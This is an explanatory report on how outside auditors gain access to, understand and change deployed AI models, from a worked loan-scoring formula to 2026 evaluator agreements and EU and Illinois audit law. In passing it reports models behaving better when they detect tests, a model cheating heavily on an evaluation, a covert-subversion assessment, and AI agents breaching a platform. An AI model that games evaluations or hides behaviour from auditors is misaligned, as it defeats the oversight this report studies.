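# Can a deployed AI model be understood and changed by auditors who did not build it?

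## What does it mean to understand a model, and to change it?

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers that software has fitted to past examples, rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to flag patients, and people ask questions of large ones that write text. A deployed model is one used on real people or real tasks, and the term also covers the settings and software that shape its outputs. An auditor, in the broad sense used here, is anyone who examines a model without having built it.

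Some auditors work in the same organisation as the builders. Large banks, for example, employ validators to check models made by colleagues or outside vendors. External auditors work elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) divides them by whether they have a contract with the organisation they audit. Regulators, journalists and non-profits usually have none. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) adds academic researchers, law firms, users and the communities that a system affects to the group without contracts. Public bodies already do some of this work. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board has analysed crashes of self-driving cars (*Outsider Oversight*, 2022).

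Auditors ask different questions about a model. A regulator may want to know whether it complies with a rule, a hired assessor whether the developer's claims about it are true, and a researcher whether it has an exploitable weakness. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), bank validators judge whether a model performs as expected, where its limits lie and whether it needs correcting. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports wanted to know which welfare recipients in Rotterdam got high scores from the city's fraud model, and why. Most of these auditors need to explain why a model produces its outputs, and then get it changed if the explanation reveals a problem. Both understanding and change come in degrees, and it helps to distinguish those degrees before asking whether outsiders can achieve either.

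### Three grades of understanding

The most modest kind of understanding is being able to predict a model's output for a new input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a strict version, simulatability, in which a person can take the input and the model's learned parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) turns the idea into tests for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Running the model does not count as understanding it, because an auditor with a copy can get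 the output for any input without being able to predict the next one.

A second kind of understanding is being able to give the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this local understanding and give the example of a rejected loan application. The reasons are statements about which inputs pushed the output in which direction and what change would have reversed the decision. Software can generate such reasons afterwards for a model that nobody can read (a post-hoc explanation), but those reasons may not be true of the model.

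The most demanding kind of understanding is identifying the computation that produces a whole class of outputs, such as every loan refusal or every wrong answer of a certain type. Researchers who attempt this with neural networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand.

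An auditor who can predict a model's outputs may still not understand how it produces them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can behave identically and yet compute their answers in radically different ways, one of them relying on a brittle shortcut. Suppose that everyone with missed payments in a bank's test file lives in the same postcode, and nobody else in the file does. A model that penalises missed payments and a model that penalises the postcode can then agree on every case in the file. An auditor could predict both models' outputs perfectly, and might find out which was which only when someone from that postcode applied with no missed payments.

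### A loan model worked by hand

A small example makes the three grades concrete. Suppose a bank decides on loans with this formula:

score = 1 + 0.02 × income in thousands − 3 × debt ratio − 0.9 × missed payments

The bank then converts the score into a probability of repayment with 1/(1 + e^−score), which always gives a number between 0 and 1, and approves the loan if the probability is at least 0.5. A score of zero gives exactly 0.5, so the bank approves any loan with a score of zero or more. This type of model is called logistic regression. The example is simplified but plausible. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason, and that the inputs included debt ratio and the number of late payments.

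An applicant with an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two missed payments scores 1 + 1 − 1.2 − 1.8 = −1.0. That gives a probability of 0.27, which is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the bank declines. Anyone who has the formula and the cut-off can do this sum for any applicant, so the outsider can predict the decision.

The same arithmetic shows why the applicant was refused. Income added 1 to the score, the debt ratio subtracted 1.2, and the missed payments subtracted 1.8, so the missed payments counted most against the applicant. With no missed payments, the score would have been 0.8 and the probability 0.69, enough for approval. With one missed payment, the probability would have been about 0.48, a narrow refusal. The applicant would also have been approved with two missed payments and an income of 100,000.

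The formula is the computation behind all refusals. The bank refuses an applicant exactly when 3 × debt ratio + 0.9 × missed payments is more than 1 + 0.02 × income. Each missed payment therefore cancels out 45,000 of income, for rich and poor applicants alike, and nothing outside the three inputs affects the decision. Testing sample applicants could not establish that last point as firmly, however many were tested.

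So an outsider with the formula has all three grades, but can't tell from the formula whether 0.9 is the right penalty. Lipton warns that the numbers in such a model are fragile, because the association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy. The −0.9 accurately describes how this model treats missed payments, but it may be a poor measure of what missed payments indicate about borrowers.

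People also make mistakes, even with simple models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to work small models by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. One model was a logistic formula with a 0.5 cut-off, laid out as a worksheet with blanks to fill in. Only 592 of the 930 got the right answer, compared with about 465 expected from guessing. More people, 717, were correct with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The participants were members of the public working with inputs labelled a, b and c, and a bank validator with a spreadsheet would surely do better. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't call a model understandable just because it belongs to a simple family. Lipton likewise argues that a person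 can't step through a linear formula with too many inputs or a decision tree that is too deep.

### Four grades of change

Suppose the auditor concludes that the bank treats missed payments too harshly. The lightest remedy is to override the output. A loan officer looks at the 0.27, decides there were special circumstances and approves the loan anyway. The model doesn't change, so the next applicant with the same figures also gets 0.27.

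The bank can also leave the formula alone and change its inputs or how it uses the result. If it lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, this applicant gets a loan, but so does everyone else whose probability falls between those two numbers, including people who were refused because of debt and never missed a payment. If it instead counts only missed payments from the past two years, and both of this applicant's are older, the count drops to zero and the probability rises to 0.69.

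Retraining is a deeper change to the model. The four numbers in the formula (1, 0.02, −3 and −0.9) are its weights, which are set by training and stay the same for every applicant. Training uses past loans whose outcome the bank knows. For each loan, the software measures the error between the model's probability and what happened. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would rise or fall as each weight increased. Suppose our declined applicant had borrowed elsewhere and repaid. With the usual measure of error, the gradient for the missed-payments weight is (0.27 − 1) × 2, or about −1.46. The minus sign means that raising the weight would reduce the error, so the software raises it slightly from −0.9 towards zero. It adjusts the other weights in the same way, then repeats the process with more loans until the error stops falling.

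Retraining means running this process again, usually on newer or better data. Fine-tuning is a milder version that continues training the finished model on some additional examples. In both cases, training sets the weights based on data the developer chooses. All four weights may change, and so may decisions about people who had no complaint.

Finally, someone can alter the weights directly. Changing the weight on missed payments from −0.9 to −0.3 raises our applicant's probability to 0.55, so they get the loan. The side effects are easy to work out in advance. Scores stay the same for applicants with no missed payments. At this income and debt ratio, applicants can now have up to two missed payments and still get a loan, whereas before a single one ruled them out.

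Auditors seldom have permission to do any of this themselves. More often they have to persuade the people who run the model, which is why the Federal Reserve says a bank's reviewers need organisational standing and influence as well as expertise and independence.

### From four weights to trillions

The loan model is easy for outsiders to understand and change because it is short and each of its parts has a name. Larger models lose both advantages, but not all in the same way.

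Rotterdam's fraud model used 315 inputs about a person and consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Lighthouse Reports explains that each tree is built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and that the model adds up their results and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Any single tree is easy to read, but a person's score depends on the answers to questions in all 500.

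*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a large collection of decision trees can be hard to interpret even for a computer. One problem it studies is finding the smallest set of inputs whose change could flip a decision. For our declined applicant, the answer is a single input, missed payments, which is easy to see from the formula. A computer can always find the answer quickly for one linear formula or one decision tree. For a large collection of trees, the problem is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case the running time of every known method becomes impractically long as the model grows. Keeping the number of trees small helps, but making each tree smaller does not. These are worst-case results, so a particular model may be easier.

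The parts of a neural network have no names either. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the result on, somewhat like thousands of small loan formulas feeding into one another. The intermediate numbers produced while the network processes one input are its activations. The +1, −1.2 and −1.8 in the loan model's worked example are similar, but everyone knows what each of those numbers stands for. In a network, training determines what each neuron responds to, and nobody writes it down. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers can regroup the activations into features that are easier to read, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of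 Inference* (2026) notes that they can do this in more than one way, and that the activations alone do not show which is right.

Even a tiny network is hard to follow by hand. Slack and colleagues asked 930 participants to work through one, and 556 got the output right. Some spent more than half an hour on it. When asked what would happen if one input changed slightly, 499 answered correctly, a result the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

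Language models are very large neural networks that take in text and produce more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Kimi blog. It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to a Chinese-language explainer, 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Nobody can step through that many calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, states that the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood.

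Language models are harder to understand than the loan model partly because of their size, and partly because questions about them are harder to pose. The loan model has two possible decisions, while a language model can answer the same request in countless ways and often words its answer differently each time. Researchers therefore test for something looser than Lipton's simulatability. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, then guesses how the model will answer the altered version. It guesses once without help and once with an explanation of the original answer. If the second guess is better, the explanation was of some use. This is a sensible test, but an explanation can pass it while leaving out nearly everything that happened inside the model. Tracing the computation itself is slow, and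 Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of one token, while the behaviour an auditor cares about may span hundreds.

Changing a language model runs into the same obstacles. A company can still use the lighter remedies, such as blocking an answer with a filter or adding standing instructions to the text the model receives. Fine-tuning works much as it does for the loan model, except that it may change billions of weights whose individual roles nobody knows. Direct alteration is harder, because no single weight corresponds to the loan model's −0.9. Researchers have techniques for finding and editing the components involved in a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues caution that locating a mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes the behaviour, does not guarantee reliable control over it.

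## What access does an auditor need, and what do auditors get?

The outsider who could explain every refusal by the loan model had a copy of its formula. Most auditors get less access than that, and the developer usually decides how much. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues sorted AI auditors' access into four kinds. Three of the names (black-box, grey-box and white-box) were already standard in software testing and computer security.

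With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as selected activations or a language model's probability for each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train it further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adopts these three definitions. Casper's fourth kind, outside-the-box access, covers information about how people built the model and how they use it: code, training data, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff. An auditor can have it with or without any of the other three.

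| Access | Questions an auditor can answer | Questions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model make this mistake? Does it treat two nearly identical applicants differently? Can a user get around its safeguards? | Why does it do this? What does it do with inputs nobody has tried? |
| Grey-box | Was the decision a close call? Did a change to the input move the probabilities, even though the answer stayed the same? | Which computation is responsible? |
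| White-box | Which internal parts produce the behaviour? What happens if someone alters them? What could the model do after further training? | What did the developer know? Do customers use this same copy? |
| Outside-the-box | What data went into training? Which faults had the developer already found? Which filters, instructions and cut-offs surround the model? | Does the model really behave as the documents describe? |

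### What outputs alone can reveal

Casper and colleagues concluded that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The loan model shows where that holds and where it doesn't.

Suppose an auditor can submit made-up applicants to the bank and sees only whether it approves or declines them. The auditor sets the debt ratio at 0.4 with no missed payments, varies the income, and finds that approvals begin at 10,000. With one missed payment, they begin at 55,000. If incomes run up to 200,000, finding each threshold to the nearest thousand takes about eight tries. A missed payment therefore cancels out 45,000 of income, as in the formula. The auditor could also tell the model that penalises missed payments from the one that penalises a postcode by inventing an applicant from that postcode with a clean record.

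An auditor who sees only decisions can't work out the weights, because doubling all four would leave every approval and refusal unchanged. If the auditor also sees probabilities and knows the model is a logistic regression, four queries are enough to find them. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns a probability p back into a score. An applicant with zero for all three inputs gets a probability of 0.731, which converts to a score of 1. Adding one missed payment gives 0.525, or a score of 0.1, so the weight on missed payments must be −0.9. Two more queries give the remaining weights.

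But this works only because the auditor has guessed the form of the model correctly. Suppose the bank's software also contains a rule that refuses anyone with an income of exactly 41,370, a debt ratio of 0.37 and no missed payments. There are about 222 million possible applicants, counting whole-number incomes up to 200,000, debt ratios in hundredths up to 1 and up to ten missed payments. A million random tests would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including the one that triggers the rule. An auditor who could read the code would see the rule immediately. Language models accept vastly more possible inputs, so the same number of tests would cover a far smaller share of them.

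So one bad output can prove that a fault exists, but even a long run of good ones can't rule faults out. Charnock and colleagues accept that black-box testing can reveal dangerous capabilities, unsafe tendencies and ways around safeguards, but they worry about false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that the tests miss. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for safety risks, adds that some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better in tests, which makes good behaviour there weaker evidence.

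Outputs are also poor evidence about causes. Apollo Research, which contributed to the Casper paper, says in a short note on it, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that it wants to establish both that a system shows a behaviour and why. Probing inputs one at a time gave a fairly good answer to "why" for a model with three inputs. For a language model, it mostly gives guesses that someone would need to check inside the model. Black-box access is therefore enough to support a claim that a model has a problem, but not to rule problems out or, in a large model, to explain their cause.

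### Grading the access and grading the conclusion

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. The scheme treats time separately.

AL1 means black-box access and minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update to an existing model. AL2 means grey-box access and substantial information, for a release with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 means white-box access and comprehensive information, which they would use for a step-change in capabilities or when the decision to deploy the model depends on the evaluation. It makes sense to consider access, information and time separately, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.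 For example, an auditor who has the weights for three days may well learn less than one who has only outputs for two months.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues place the best of current practice at this level. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

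High access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An auditor could have all the weights of the model a company handed over and still have to rely on the company's claim that its customers use the same model.

### What outside evaluators usually get

Auditors often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The same paper found periods ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model, find mistakes in their own set-up and rerun their tests.

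Investigations on a company's premises can be just as rushed. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after later visits. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

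Two of the three came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR also evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and its report describes a fairly generous arrangement of the older kind. OpenAI let METR query the final version of the model and a "railfree" version over the internet. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent, and answered a questionnaire about risks. By Charnock's definitions, this was still black-box access, with some outside-the-box information.

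That information affected the result. METR tried to measure how long a software task could be, in hours of human work, before the model failed half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, but it still judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared.

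METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before it was published. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review would look only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

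### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of "embedded" outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the proposal a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

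On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, made a broader but vaguer promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can still choose who examines it and how.

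Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

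Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They said an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture could find the first condition hard to meet, because its consulting business helps companies adopt AI.

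METR, which is using its own funds, got more detailed terms from Anthropic in October. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Not seeing the architecture would seriously hinder an auditor who wanted to trace the model's computation. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

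This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says its partnerships with organizations other than METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he now wants lawmakers to include embedded evaluators in AI legislation.

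### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to some of the resources its own researchers use. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at various stages of training. The terms vary widely between assessors.

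Apollo is to send six people to OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs among the material they are due to see. They can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

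Apollo plans to publish two reports. Its terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers should therefore at least learn where evidence is missing. METR had no guaranteed right to tell them this about GPT-5.6 Sol.

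METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a phase of training in which the model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for that work, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor, as thezvi also remarks.

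Few people outside OpenAI think this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both positions.

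The argument became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised and was treating one part of one model's training as the assessment's entire scope. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at first. He said assessors have the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during negotiations. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

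The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because a company's largest training run can be a great deal of material and still be only one part of one model's training. Apollo's task includes judging the broad claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that models never attempted to do so during internal use. Evidence from one run could reveal a problem in that run, but it couldn't support either claim for OpenAI's models in general. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, but talks were still going on when Infobae reported the dispute on 5 December, so that may change.

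### Why developers hold back, and what might help

Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access, and Charnock and colleagues list several. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Deeper access could also make it easier to steal the weights. Someone who reviews several companies might unintentionally pass trade secrets between them.

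Even probabilities can reveal confidential details about a model. Four of them were enough to work out the whole loan formula, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which a language model's probabilities exposed details of its size and architecture. Probabilities are also useful to auditors, so developers can't treat them as harmless or as irrelevant to an audit.

Employees also have to spend time setting up access, supervising visitors and answering questions, and a long evaluation may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, so that companies don't have to negotiate every term afresh, and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation.

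The simplest protection against leaks is to have the auditor work on site, on the company's computers, with a temporary account that opens only the necessary files. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors in similar ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Apollo Research proposes that a third party review sensitive internals but report only its conclusion. Both ideas keep secrets safe, but they require the public to trust the people who see the material.

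A controlled interface lets auditors work remotely. The auditor sends a request such as "return the activations of this layer for this input", and the company's software runs it and returns the results. The weights never leave the company's machines. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that remote evaluations with this deeper access need safeguards for evaluators as well as for the model's owner.

Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer learns the questions in a private test, it can train the model to answer them, and the test no longer measures much. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call the problem of protecting both sides' information "mutual privacy".

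One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer and auditor first agree on the program that will run. The developer then loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed result, perhaps a single score, comes out. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle very large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale, and they note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Enclaves are also less useful to an auditor who needs to browse the files and follow up on surprises than to one who knows in advance which test to run.

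### Is the audited model the one in use?

Customers learn little from an audit if the audited model is not the one the company serves them. This can happen innocently, because companies keep updating models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

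The first safeguard is a fixed version of the model, which the developer promises not to alter and offers to auditors and customers under the same name. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to this version after newer ones appear, so that others can repeat the tests. But the name doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged, because the company controls which model runs under it.

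A cryptographic hash identifies the exact file a label refers to. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. If the bank changed the weight on missed payments from −0.9 to −0.3, the new string would look nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The auditor records the model's hash during the audit and later compares it with the hash of the model in use. The developer can publish the hash, since it doesn't disclose the weights of a large model.

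But someone has to compute the second hash on the computer that serves customers. Otherwise a company could report the old hash while running a new model file. An enclave can help because its processor can sign a statement of what it has loaded. The hash must also cover more than the weights. If the bank raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, it would refuse more applicants without changing the weights file.

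Auditors without access to those computers can instead compare outputs from the audited copy and the live service. With the loan model, they can submit the same applicants to both, and any difference in the probabilities shows that something has changed. A language model's wording varies even when nothing has changed, so the auditor has to compare many answers.

Suppose an auditor asks both systems the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and the audited copy answers yes 12 times and the live service 15 times. A gap at least that large would appear about 40% of the time even if the models were identical. If the auditor asks 200 times and gets 120 and 150, the proportions are the same, but chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to think the systems differ.

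Model equality testing extends this idea to whole passages of text. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from both systems and uses a formula to score how similar each pair of answers is. If both systems run the same model with the same settings, answers from different systems should be as similar, on average, as answers from the same system. If they are less similar by more than chance would explain, the model or the settings differ.

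These comparisons need only black-box access to the live service, but they share its weaknesses. They can miss a change that affects only prompts the auditor didn't try, and a company that recognised the test prompts could send them to the audited copy. The auditor also can't tell from a difference in outputs whether the company replaced the model, compressed it to save money or edited its standing instructions, and has to ask the company.

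## Who can require access, an explanation or a change?

An auditor depends on a company's goodwill for answers unless a law requires the company to reply. The outside evaluators of OpenAI and Anthropic gained access by agreement, on terms the companies helped to write. Legislators in Europe and the United States have started to create powers to inspect a model, to hear the reasons for a decision and to force a change, all without the company's consent. These powers mostly belong to different people. Someone refused a loan can demand reasons but can't inspect the model, and an auditor in Illinois will be able to demand documents but not to order the developer to fix anything.

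### Powers to look inside

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores borrowers or screens job applicants. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model or system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

The European Commission has the power to inspect general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already demanded is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to matter across the EU. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

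The article mentions access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission may ask for access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and everything the provider's employees can see, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions secret.

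On paper, this is deeper access than METR got from Anthropic, since METR can't see the model's architecture. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a narrow question may justify only narrow access. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and when judging their independence it must consider any contract they had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the organisations that have learned most about these models through inside access.

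National market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys, supervise most high-risk systems. They have full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have not settled the question. The loan model's code would probably contain the whole formula, but a neural network's code describes how the layers fit together, and the weights are usually in a separate file that Article 74 doesn't mention.

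An authority may also be unable to get the information it needs when a system runs on another company's general-purpose model. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the office considers relevant, as the European Commission's *Article 75* page explains.

National authorities can make little use of these powers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them days beforehand. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities.

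The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms. For these systems, the office can order companies to provide access and explanations, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

Those platforms already undergo yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of that act requires the platform to pay an independent auditor, give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer the auditor's questions. This access is broad, but the auditor uses it to judge whether the platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation system. Under the Omnibus, officials also start from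 these risk assessments and audits when they examine an AI system inside a platform.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

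According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes. Whether this includes the weights will depend on what the audit needs. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and the internal controls that support it. An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised has a good case for seeing test records, but a weaker one for tracing the model's computation.

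### Rights to reasons

People affected by a decision can sometimes demand an explanation themselves. The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court called CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

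The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice ruled in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. CK could therefore claim an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, the agency that scored her, as well as complain to the phone company. An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't given her one, and a court in Vienna then had to work out what explanation it owed her.

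According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to get her data, the formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

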